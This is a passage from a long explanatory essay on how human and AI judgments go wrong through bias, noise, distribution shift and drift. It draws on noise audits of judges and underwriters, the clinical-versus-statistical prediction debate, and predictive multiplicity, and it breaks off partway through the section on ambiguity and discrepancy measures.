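# How AI systems become inconsistent or wrong: noise, drift, poor data and conflicting information

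## Bias, noise, distribution shift and drift: what each term means

Noise, in the study of judgment, is unwanted variation among judgments of the same case. *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, made the term widely known. It describes how far doctors, judges and insurance underwriters differ over identical cases, and it proposes rules and algorithms as one remedy. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make such judgments too. A system may give different answers to the same case (noise), give everybody the same wrong answer (bias), or grow less accurate as the world moves away from the data it learned from (distribution shift or drift). These failures are easy to mix up, partly because a single wrong answer looks the same whichever of them produced it.

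### From training data to an answer

A traditional computer program follows rules that a programmer wrote. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a book notice in the *Michigan Law Review*, gives the example of a program that tells knock-knock jokes. The programmer supplies a template and lists of names and punchlines, and the computer fills in the template from the lists. With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies a collection of existing jokes, called the training data. The computer produces an attempt, and a training procedure compares it with the examples and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, so that the next attempt is closer. This repeats for a very long time. The result is the trained model, a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. After training, the weights stay the same until somebody changes them.

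A language model is a model of this kind whose task in training was to predict how a text continues. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What the user types is the prompt. The context is everything that goes into the model when it produces the next token: the prompt, any instructions from the company that runs the service, attached documents, and the answer so far. From the context the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

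$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and starts again. $T$ is the temperature, which the user or the operator sets. If only two tokens are possible, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1, the chance of "yes" is 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Close to zero, the software picks the top-scoring token practically every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. At ordinary settings, the same weights can produce "yes" to a prompt and "no" to the same prompt a minute later without any malfunction, because each answer is one draw from a distribution of possible answers.

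### The error equation

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates bias and noise with teams of friends at a shooting range. One team shows bias: its shots land close together but well off the bull's-eye, as they might if the rifle had a bent sight. Another team shows noise, with shots scattered all around the bull's-eye. From behind the targets, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, the scatter is still plain, but nobody can tell whether a tight cluster is on or off the bull's-eye. You can therefore measure noise without knowing the right answer, but you need the right answer to measure bias.

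Bias here has its statistical meaning, the average error of a set of judgments. Discrimination can cause bias in this sense, but the two are not the same.

The arithmetic that joins the two is short. Take one case whose right answer is $t$, and several judgments $x_i$ whose average is $m$. Each error splits into two pieces, $x_i - t = (m - t) + (x_i - m)$. Square this and average it over all the judgments, and the cross term drops out, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

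**mean squared error = bias² + noise variance**

where the bias is $m - t$ and the noise variance is the average of $(x_i - m)^2$. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, write the last term as noise squared, which comes to the same thing if "noise" means the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Kahneman, talking to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, called the equation "completely trivial" and nonetheless extremely important, since it puts noise on the same footing as bias, which everyone already regards as a serious problem.

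Noise variance can be divided into three parts. Level noise is variation in how severe judges are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how judges rank or weigh particular cases, so that one is hard on fraud and another on assault. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times, because of tiredness or mood, for example. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of grant reviewing, lists the three separately. The book counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, and Wahid and colleagues follow it. Separate parts are easier to calculate with, so from here on "pattern noise" means only the stable part.

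### A worked example

Two judges each sentence the same two cases on two separate occasions, with no memory of the earlier decision. The sentences are in months.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 10 and 14 | 22 and 26 | 18 |
| Judge B | 22 and 26 | 26 and 30 | 26 |
| Case average | 18 | 26 | 22 |

Judge A averages 18 months and Judge B averages 26, so each is 4 months from the overall average of 22. The variance due to level is therefore 4² = 16.

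*Pattern.* If the judges differed only in severity, A would always be 4 months below the case average and B 4 months above. A's averages for cases 1 and 2 would then be 14 and 22, and B's would be 22 and 30. A's actual averages are 12 and 24, and B's are 24 and 28. A is more lenient on case 1 than A's overall severity predicts, and tougher on case 2. Each of the four averages differs from its prediction by 2 months, so the pattern component is 2² = 4.

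*Occasion.* Within each pair, both sentences lie 2 months from the pair's own average. Again 2² = 4.

The total noise variance is 16 + 4 + 4 = 24, which makes the standard deviation about 4.9 months. Only the variances add up. The standard deviations of the three parts are 4, 2 and 2, and their sum, 8, means nothing. (All these figures treat the two judges as the entire bench. A researcher who had sampled two judges from a larger bench would need a correction for the small sample.)

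The calculations so far have not required knowing the right sentences. Suppose they are 15 and 23 months. The case averages are 18 and 26, so the bias is 3 months in both cases. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the average variance, or 9 + 24 = 33. The eight individual errors give the same result. Their squares are 25, 1, 49, 121, 1, 9, 9 and 49, which sum to 264, and 264 / 8 = 33.

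Bias has to be calculated separately for each case. If the right sentences had been 15 and 29 months, the judges would have been 3 months too harsh in case 1 and 3 months too lenient in case 2. Their average error over both cases would have been zero, even though the sentences would have been no more accurate overall. Averaging the squares of the two biases still gives 9.

The difference between the cases is not noise either, because case 2 is more serious and should get a longer sentence. The variance of all eight sentences pooled together is 40, of which 16 comes from the cases themselves. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. If everyone agrees that 60 of 100 benchmark sentences are plausible and 40 are not, the usual formula for pattern noise, as they present it, gives 0.49 instead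 of zero, so they propose a modified one. They also write that level noise is zero only when judges decide identically, which isn't quite right. If one judge gives 10 and 30 months for two cases and another gives 30 and 10, their averages are the same, so their level noise is zero and all their disagreement is pattern noise.

Older research uses different terms for much of this. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* divides noise into intra-rater reliability (whether one person stays consistent over time) and inter-rater reliability (whether several people agree). Intra-rater reliability corresponds to occasion noise, and inter-rater reliability combines the other types.

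### Models in the place of judges

The same arithmetic works when the judges are language models. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in the German public sector, used three language models to score the same answers and ran one of them ten times. That judge's scores varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality being scored. Between the three judges, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221. This is two to four times as large, or roughly five to seventeen times as large in variance, the scale on which the parts add up. Some of the gap arose because some judges were stricter than others. On faithfulness to the source text, for example, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823. In this trial, the choice of judge affected the scores more than occasion noise did.

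Separating pattern noise from occasion noise requires repeated runs. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) splits the variance of language models' scores into a part due to the texts, a part due to the provider (some companies' models score higher throughout, which is level noise) and a residual. The residual mixes random variation with real differences in how particular models interpret particular texts. In the courtroom example, the two would be mixed in the same way if each judge had seen each case only once.

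"Variance" is also ambiguous when the judge is a machine. Statisticians who study learning methods usually retrain a model many times, with different random starting points or different samples of data, and measure how much the resulting models disagree. This corresponds to level and pattern noise, because each retraining produces a new judge. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, keep one model fixed and, in most of their tests, ask it the same thing at least 30 times. The variance in its answers corresponds to occasion noise, and they call the share of error that comes from this variance error-incoherence. A model could do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

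### When the cases change, and when time passes

Distribution shift is a change in the cases, whereas all the terms so far describe one set of cases with fixed right answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$, meaning that the data a model receives in use follow a different probability distribution from the data it learned from. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues point out in *dashi* (2026) that the distribution may differ between periods or between places. For example, a shift can occur on the day a second hospital installs a model that learned from the first hospital's patients.

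Drift means change over time. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the right answer, as when a new law makes a lower sentence correct for the same offence. Some sources, including *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, use "concept drift" and "concept shift" interchangeably. Keeping "drift" for changes over time is clearer, because the relationship between inputs and right answers can also differ between two hospitals at the same time. Model drift is the umbrella term for any change in a deployed system's accuracy or behaviour. Behaviour drift is model drift caused by a change to the system itself, as when the company replaces the weights or rewrites the instructions.

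A distribution shift can increase the average noise even if neither of the two judges changes. Suppose that next year nine in ten cases resemble case 1 and one in ten resembles case 2. The judges disagree much more about case 1, where the noise variance is 40, than about case 2, where it is 8. The average noise variance therefore rises from 24 to 36.8, and the mean squared error from 33 to 45.8. An auditor who saw only these overall figures might well conclude that the judges had become erratic, when only the mix of cases had changed.

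Suppose instead that the mix of cases stays the same, but a new law lowers the right sentences from 15 and 23 to 12 and 20. This is concept drift. The bias doubles to 6, and the mean squared error rises to 36 + 24 = 60. The noise is still 24, so monitoring the judges' consistency would not reveal the change.

Occasion noise and drift are the hardest to tell apart. In the table, the larger number of each pair comes second. If that order has nothing to do with when the sentences were given, the 4-month gaps are occasion noise. But if every lower sentence dates from January and every higher one from June, the same eight numbers suggest that both judges have become 4 months harsher. It takes more than two dated occasions to see whether the sentences vary around a fixed average or the average itself is changing.

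### Three awkward cases

A model that always gives 21 months in case 1 and 29 in case 2 has no noise and a bias of 6. Its mean squared error is therefore 36, slightly worse than the 33 of the two judges who disagreed. A noise audit, which measures how much many judges vary when they assess the same cases independently, would find nothing wrong with a thousand copies of this model. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* cites Kahneman and his co-authors for the general rule that noise shows there is error, but a lack of noise doesn't rule error out.

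Something similar happens when a court gives all its cases to one judge. Level and pattern noise disappear because there are no other judges to differ from. The mean squared error falls from 33 to 9 if the court chooses Judge A, but rises to 57 if it chooses Judge B. B's severity, which counted partly as noise when the judges shared the cases, now counts entirely as bias. Replacing all the judges with a single model also removes level and pattern noise, but the error can rise or fall depending on the model.

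*A model that is accurate but different every day.* Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gets 90% of them right each day, but makes its mistakes on a fresh tenth of the questions. If the mistakes fall independently, any two days' answers match on 82% of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²), so for nearly one person in five the answer depends on the day. This is occasion noise, and a daily accuracy figure hides it completely. It isn't drift, because Friday's answers are no further from Monday's than Tuesday's were. With numerical answers, "accurate but variable" is close to a contradiction anyway. A model whose sentences average exactly 15 and 23 but land 6 months too high or too low each time has a mean squared error of 36, the same as the model that never budges. (Wording is a different matter. Two replies that recommend the same sentence in different words are the same judgment.)

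Kahneman told Nesterak that noise means unwanted variability, the sort that hurts an organisation trying to speak with one voice, and that nobody should want identical film reviewers or a uniform creative process. By that definition, the spread of ideas in a brainstorming session isn't noise, however large its variance, because the session is meant to produce different ideas.

Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025), in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, object to defining noise as undesirable variation, because whether variation is undesirable depends on one's perspective, and it may be informative either way. The *Michigan Law Review* notice questions why, in a court with lenient and average judges, the lenient ones should count as noisy. These are fair objections to the word, but the variance is the same whether or not anyone minds it. They do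 mean that somebody has to say what the answers are for before calling their variation a fault. A company might want its language model to suggest twenty different names for a product but quote every customer the same price. Even welcome disagreement can be too large when the process has to produce a decision. Hesselberg and colleagues grant that reviewers may have good reasons to differ, but compare the process to a thermometer, which is still usable if its readings vary by 0.3 °C but not if they vary by 3 °C, whatever the reason.

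### Noise in data and noise in judgments

Engineers used the term "noisy data" long before the book appeared, but with a different meaning. Noise in data is error or random clutter in the material itself, such as a misspelt word, a faulty sensor reading or a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". A single record can contain it. Noise in judgments exists only across several judgments of the same case, and, as Kahneman stressed to Nesterak, no one can find it in any particular one of them. Either kind can occur without the other, so judges may still disagree when their files contain no errors.

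Each can cause the other, however. People supply many of the "right answers" that developers use to train and test AI systems, so their disagreements end up in the data as label noise. When Kejriwal and colleagues audited such answers in tests of common sense, they found that the noise could change the measured performance of human test-takers by almost 10 percent in some cases, and that of ChatGPT by more than 4 percent. The error equation shows why a score can change when the system being tested has not. If the sentences treated as correct in the courtroom example were themselves randomly 2 months too high or too low, the measured mean squared error would rise from 33 to 37, and the extra 4 would come from those reference sentences rather than from the judges. Textbooks call this part irreducible noise and give it its own term in the equation, which Hägele and colleagues assume to be zero.

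Messy text can also make an AI judge inconsistent. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested language models on choosing between two options or neither, first from clean text and then from the same text with informal changes such as added social-media filler words. The locally run models used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, so any change in their decisions came from the text. With a realistic amount of filler, a Llama model reversed about 12% of its decisions. The GPT model changed only about 2% under any single kind of informal change.

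## Noise in human judgment and the claim that algorithms have none

Psychologists and criminologists were measuring inconsistency in people decades before anyone measured it in language models. The usual method is the noise audit.

### Underwriters and claims adjusters

The best-known audit in *Noise* took place at an insurance company, where two of the book's three authors had underwriters price identical policies and claims adjusters set payouts for identical claims. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a median difference of 55% among the underwriters and 43% among the adjusters. The authors also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts, and the median answer was 10%.

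These percentages are relative differences. Collins explains in a blog post on the method that you divide the gap between two people's figures by their average, and repeat this for every possible pair. Quotes of $200 and $400 are $200 apart and average $300, so they differ by about 67%. Readingraphics, a publisher of book summaries, illustrates the 55% with quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 for the same client. A client who happened to get the second underwriter would pay 76% more than with the first. If the quotes follow a bell curve, two random ones lie on average about 1.13 standard deviations apart, so a 55% gap means a standard deviation of roughly half the average quote.

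A single score like this doesn't show which kind of noise a company has. If some underwriters quote high on every risk, management could correct their quotes by a fixed percentage, but that wouldn't work if underwriters disagree about which risks are bad. The cost of the noise is also less certain than the noise itself. The figure in the summaries, hundreds of millions of dollars, comes from an executive's estimate of business lost through high quotes plus losses on policies priced too low.

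### Sixteen invented cases

*Noise* also describes a study of US federal judges, and the study's design and tables are public. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) drew on interviews with 264 active district judges in the autumn of 1979, though its tables cover 208. Each judge read the same 16 invented cases, eight bank robberies and eight frauds. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the offender's age and record and the amount of money involved. The judges could combine prison, supervised time and a fine however they liked, and had to state the sentence the offender should actually serve. The average sentence was 84 months in prison.

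The researchers then divided up the variance of the sentences:

| Decision | Case | Judge | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervised time | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The first column reflects agreed differences between the cases, not noise. The second is level noise. The third is mostly pattern noise, mixed with occasion noise that can't be separated out because no judge saw a case twice. Clancy and his co-authors say it also includes some interaction between the facts of a case. For prison terms, they trace 22.8 of the 34 percentage points to judges weighing particular facts differently. The largest part of that, 11.7 points, concerned the offence itself, with some judges relatively harder on robbers and others on fraudsters. Noise therefore makes up at least 44%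 of the variance in prison terms, and possibly 55%.

These shares depend on the choice of cases. The researchers used extreme cases, such as no previous arrests against twelve arrests and four convictions, or less than $1,000 against more than $100,000. Cases that far apart inflate the first column. With a more ordinary set of cases, noise would have made up a larger share, even if the same judges had disagreed by the same number of months.

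The thin descriptions, on the other hand, may have exaggerated the disagreement, because judges who knew more than seven facts might have agreed more. Clancy and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat the figures as indicators, not precise measures, of disparity in real courts. They did check whether the judges had answered carelessly. Later in the interview, the judges directly rated how much each fact should matter, and these ratings closely matched their sentences, with correlations above 0.9 in some cases. Such a close match would be unlikely if the judges had picked numbers without thinking.

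Popular accounts tend to cite the most extreme results. Paul Rand, who interviewed Sunstein for a University of Chicago podcast, says that the judges were unanimous about a prison term in only three of the 16 cases, and that in one case the mean term was 8.5 years and the longest was life. The life sentence may have come from one unusual judge, so the variance shares, which draw on every judge's answers, are better evidence.

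### One offender, 232 sentences

A sceptic can still object that the interviewed judges had nothing at stake. Andrzej Uhl, a criminologist at Cambridge, calls such answers "cheap talk" because a busy judge spends five minutes on a made-up case and then names a sentence, so the researcher may mistake inattention for a real difference of opinion. Comparing sentences from real cases avoids this problem, but no two real cases are identical, and some of the apparent noise will come from details that the court records leave out.

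Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, avoided both problems by studying the Polish exam for early-career judges. All 232 candidates received the same court file of more than 100 pages and had 390 minutes to write a sentencing judgment and justify it at length. Their careers depended on the result, and none of them knew that anyone would later compare the sentences. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports that 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. At those rates, two candidates picked at random would disagree about the type of punishment roughly 61% of the time. Even when candidates agreed on the type, fines varied by orders of magnitude and prison terms ranged from a few months to several years.

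Inattention is a poor explanation for these results. Candidates who want to become judges have good reason to read the file carefully, and six and a half hours is enough time to do it. Differences in experience can't account for much of the spread either, since everyone was at the same early stage. In a sample that mixed new and veteran judges, it would be harder to separate noise from the effect of experience.

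They were candidates, however, not sitting judges. Years on the bench might teach people the usual sentence for a theft, which would reduce the noise. But Uhl suspects that judges rarely discover how harsh they are compared with colleagues, because they assume that everyone does the same as they do. If so, experience wouldn't help much. Some candidates may also have chosen a conventional sentence because they thought the examiners would like it. Since each candidate sentenced only one case, once, the exam can't show how much of the spread was level, pattern or occasion noise.

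### The same person on another day

Occasion noise is harder to measure because people remember their earlier answers, so Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen hid the repeats in a 2007 study of software development. Seven experienced professionals estimated the work needed for 60 tasks over three months, and six of the tasks came up twice. A person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average, though this figure is rough because the study was small. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) cite this result in *(De)Noise*, along with a finding that pathologists' two assessments of the same biopsy at different times had a correlation of only 0.61. If each assessment is a stable opinion plus an independent disturbance of constant size, 39% of the variance in a pathologist's scores is occasion noise.

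The most famous claim about judges' moods comes from a study with no such control. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Many readers concluded that hungry judges refuse parole.

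Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the cases weren't heard in random order. The parole boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and his co-authors responded that the pattern survived when they controlled for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer. If judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, quick refusals will cluster at the end of the session even if nobody's mood changes, and his simulations showed that this could produce a large part of the drop. The study can't show how much hunger matters, because it compares different prisoners at different hours.

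Even without this example, there is evidence that judges are not impartial. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviewed a wide range of experiments and field studies and concluded that several legally irrelevant factors influence judges, including the demographic characteristics of judges and litigants. Some of those influences are bias rather than noise, though.

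### Formulas against experts

An obvious way to reduce this variation is to give people less to decide. The US Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 required judges to follow sentencing guidelines, until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Rand cites a study in which harsh judges gave sentences almost three months longer than their colleagues did under the mandatory guidelines, and about twice that afterwards. A formula goes further than guidelines because it replaces human weighing of the facts altogether.

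In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert combines the information in their head. In statistical prediction, a formula combines it using weights based on records of earlier cases, though people may still have to collect the information. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on outcomes such as success in training or relapse into crime, and in all but one the formula did at least about as well as the experts. A 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. In many of the studies the two methods were about equally accurate, and in a few the experts were clearly better.

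Formulas might outperform human judges because their weights are better or because they apply the weights consistently. Lewis Goldberg separated these explanations in 1970 using data from 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a linear formula, a weighted sum of the test scores, to match the clinician's judgments as closely as possible. He didn't use the correct diagnoses to fit the formulas, yet most of them were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

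The lens model, a tool from the psychology of judgment, makes the mechanism explicit. Its equation splits a judge's accuracy $r_a$, the correlation between the judgments and the truth:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$R_e$ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the truth, and $R_s$ measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge's judgments. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions and is high if the judge weighs the facts sensibly. $C$ is the correlation between the two formulas' errors and is positive if the judge has valid insight that no weighted sum can express.

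Suppose that $G = 0.9$, $R_e = 0.6$, $R_s = 0.8$ and $C = 0$. The judge's accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.43$. Goldberg's method replaces the judge with the judge's own formula, whose output is perfectly predictable, so $R_s$ becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.54. The judge is more accurate than the formula only if the second term makes up the difference, which here requires $C$ to exceed about 0.23. A shortfall in $R_s$ is therefore a defect if the judge applies the same beliefs erratically, but an asset if the judge notices, say, that two symptoms together mean something that neither means alone.

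Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) apply the same model to disagreement between people. If two judges weigh every fact identically but each has an $R_s$ of 0.8, and their deviations are unrelated, their judgments correlate at only $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so they can still disagree often. Because the equation uses correlations, it doesn't measure differences in averages, such as one judge adding two years to every sentence. An auditor would have to measure that difference, called level noise, separately.

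The gain in Goldberg's data was small. In a 1979 summary, Robyn Dawes reported that the clinicians' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the correct diagnosis, compared with 0.31 for the formulas modelled on them. Formulas with random weights, correct only in whether each score counted for or against psychosis, reached 0.30, so consistency evidently mattered more than precise weights. But a formula fitted to the correct diagnoses reached 0.46, a far larger gain than came from removing the clinicians' inconsistency.

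### The argument that a rule has no noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein draw on this research when they recommend rules and algorithms. Sunstein put the claim about noise most bluntly in the University of Chicago podcast, where he said that algorithms "spit out the same answer every time". Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, writes that "algorithms eliminate noise". As an argument it looks like this:

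1. A fixed rule gives one output for each input.
2. Noise is unwanted variation among judgments of the same case.
3. So a fixed rule has no noise.

The conclusion needs one more premise, that the same case always arrives as the same input.

Lauren Yu's notice in the *Michigan Law Review*, *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, is the most detailed criticism of this part of the book. She mainly objects that the authors put all mechanical methods in one category, from "hire anyone who completed high school" to machine learning. A programmer can say what a hand-written rule will do, but the people who build a machine learning system may be unable to state the rule it has learned.

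Learned rules do differ from hand-written ones, but that doesn't refute the first premise. Once training stops, a learned rule can be as fixed as a hand-written one. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, gives the same defendant the same result every time, whether a lawyer drew it or a computer derived it. A hand-written program can also be inconsistent, because its author can tell it to pick an answer at random. The premise does fail for language models, which usually draw their answers at random, and for systems that are retrained, since retraining on the same data can produce a different model. Yu mentions the randomness of training only in passing.

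She puts more emphasis on the noise in the data. Models learn from human decisions, which are noisy, so a model "may very well learn the patterns of that noise". Goldberg's result suggests otherwise, because his formulas learned from inconsistent clinicians and were more consistent than the clinicians were.

A model trained on human decisions can average out their noise or copy it, depending on the model and the kind of noise. A simple model with plenty of examples predicts something close to the average decision for cases of a given description. If 100 judges chosen at random have sentenced near-identical offenders, and the noise variance is 24 as in the courtroom example, the variance of their average is only 0.24. The effect of a judge's bad mood mostly disappears, because nothing in the file predicts it. A very flexible model may instead memorise its examples (overfitting). A new defendant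 who resembles one earlier defendant will then get whatever that one judge decided on a bad afternoon, and will get it on every run. Yu allows such a model to be described as noisy, because it copies unwanted variation, or as noiseless, because it repeats itself exactly. By the definition used here it has no occasion noise, but two defendants with trivial differences can still receive very different sentences.

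Level noise is different, because if a model is trained only on sentences from the harshest judges, more of their sentences will not average the harshness away. Yu says that the model would "amplify the level noise", but if only one model is in use, the harshness becomes bias, as it did when the court gave every case to Judge B.

### One case, several inputs

The unstated premise is the weakest part of the argument, and Yu says little about it beyond remarking that people write the prompts. A rule works on somebody's record of a case rather than on the case itself, and two people can record the same case differently.

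Sunstein's own comparison of algorithms with the Apgar score shows the difficulty. A doctor or midwife uses the score to assess a newborn baby on five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone. Adding up the five numbers is mechanical, but two midwives may disagree about whether the baby's muscle tone deserves a 1 or a 2. Sunstein acknowledges that the score involves judgment and calls it only "a little like an algorithm". He claims only that it reduces noise.

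For a linear rule one can calculate how much noise gets through. Suppose the rule multiplies each recorded fact $x_k$ by a weight $w_k$ and adds up the results. If the people who fill in the form record fact $k$ with variance $s_k^2$ for the same case, and their errors are independent, then the output for that case has variance

$$\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2$$

A sentencing rule that adds 6 months for each previous conviction is consistent, but its sentences will still vary if clerks disagree about what counts as a conviction. If their counts for the same offender have a standard deviation of half a conviction, the sentences will have a standard deviation of 3 months. Rules with a cut-off can produce larger differences, since one disputed conviction may move somebody from probation to prison.

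It may not even be clear when two cases are the same. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist who reviewed *Noise* for the Los Angeles Review of Books, is more enthusiastic about machines than its authors and writes that a model given an input "will always make the same decision". But he also observes that two insurance applications are easier to match than two crimes. An insurer's form already reduces a client to a list of facts. A crime has no such form until someone designs one, and whatever the designer leaves out can no longer affect the decision. This can be an advantage, and Yu accepts that a model that never receives the weather report probably won't be swayed by the weather, unless something else in the file correlates with it.

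### The same mistake everywhere

A consistent rule can also be consistently wrong. Yu's example is a risk-assessment tool used by courts in many parts of the United States. Journalists at ProPublica found that it was much more likely to label Black defendants as high risk than white ones. The company behind it replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Yu thinks the tool predicted the wrong outcome. The courts wanted to know who would commit a crime, but the tool predicted who would be arrested, and biased policing makes those two groups differ.

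She also argues that such a model reduces noise but increases bias, and that this contradicts the book's assumption that the two contribute independently to error. There is no contradiction, because the error equation describes a given set of judgments and holds however much bias and noise they contain. It doesn't imply that replacing the judges would change one without changing the other.

Two sets of judgments with the same mean squared error can also have different consequences. When judges err independently, a person treated wrongly by one judge may do better before another, and excessive and lenient sentences partly offset each other in the total prison population. A shared error affects the same kind of person in every court, and its effects accumulate. Over 10,000 cases, a bias of 3 extra months per sentence adds 30,000 months of imprisonment, while independent errors with a standard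 deviation of 4.9 months would typically leave a net error of around 490 months.

On the other hand, a shared error is easier to find and challenge. Yu notes that in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) employees failed to get a class action accepted, partly because they couldn't show that thousands of managers' separate decisions about pay and promotion had a common direction. If one model had made the decisions, the pattern might have been visible.

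### What the authors can answer

Most of Sunstein's published statements predate Yu's April 2024 notice, but they contain a fairly strong answer to it. He never claimed that an algorithm is good just because it is free of noise. In the podcast he says straight away that algorithms "might be biased, or they might be ridiculous", and in *Governing by Algorithm* he concedes that they can perpetuate discrimination through their inputs or what they are designed to predict, which is Yu's objection to the risk tool.

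His better argument is that human judges have both bias and noise, so an algorithm can improve on them without being unbiased. In the courtroom example, the judges' mean squared error was 33. A noiseless model trained on the average of their sentences would have only their bias of 3 months, and so a mean squared error of 9. Even a model that was wrong by 5.7 months in every case, nearly twice the judges' bias, would do no worse than the judges by this measure. To rebut the argument for a particular court, a critic has to show not just that the algorithm is biased, but that it adds more squared bias than the noise it removes.

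In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein uses bail decisions as evidence. He cites an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as judges do, and says the algorithm succeeds because it is less biased and "not at all noisy". It is unclear how much of the gain comes from removing noise, because the mistakes he describes, such as giving too much weight to the current charge, are systematic ones that judges tend to share. He also cautions that algorithms usually beat people by only a modest margin and can't foresee events that depend on chance meetings or on what other people happen to do.

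This answer works for a fixed model that receives the same record of a case each time. It doesn't cover the clerk who fills in the record or the official who may overrule the result. Each override is a human judgment, and different officials will override different cases. *Noise* favors keeping people in ultimate control, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out, and besides replacing human judges it suggests two milder remedies: algorithms that advise people, and common procedures for gathering and weighing information.

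Advice can reduce noise even when people are free to ignore it. Grgić-Hlača and her colleagues asked 643 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates. Some reviewed them one at a time without help, and others saw a machine's prediction for each apartment. The machine's advice made people revise more often, and it brought their final estimates closer to the true prices and to one another. A second method also helped, but less. The software showed each participant pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people, so that they could reconsider their estimates. This method needs no data on true prices, so it could also work for judgments with no agreed right answer, but it pulls people towards the majority even when the majority is wrong.

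## Equally accurate models that decide the same case differently

A fixed model gives the same answer each time it receives the same record. But the company that trained it could easily have ended up with a different model, about as accurate, that would have rejected some of the people this one accepts. The company won't notice this unless it trains more than one model and compares their decisions.

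Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. Always using the same seed makes the result reproducible, but the result still depends on an arbitrary number. Engineers also choose which records to use, which facts to include and how to handle missing values. If a person's income is missing, they might fill in the average, fill in zero or drop the record. Often several options are equally defensible. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites studies in which data preparation strongly affected how many models performed nearly as well as the best one and how differently those models behaved.

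### How far two good models can disagree

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets 90 out of 100 right. They disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong. If they make the same ten mistakes, they never disagree. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 18 cases, as with the model whose mistakes changed daily. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 20, the maximum. The accuracy figures alone can't show which of these is true.

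*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example of the worst case. The example has 100 data points, described by two yes-or-no facts, with 25 points for each combination. The right answer is "yes" if exactly one of the facts is true. A linear classifier, which adds up weights and compares the total with a cut-off, can't represent this rule, so it must get at least one group of 25 wrong. Four classifiers get only one group wrong, and it is a different group for each. All four are 75% accurate, but any two of them disagree on 50 points, and every point's answer depends on which classifier the developer picks. More data of the same kind wouldn't resolve the disagreement, but a more flexible type of model would.

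### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Predictive multiplicity is the existence of several models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree on individual cases. To measure it, Marx and his co-authors take the most accurate model they can find, $h_0$, and compare it with every model $h$ of the same type whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Many researchers call this collection of near-best models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. For $n$ cases $x_i$, the two usual measures are

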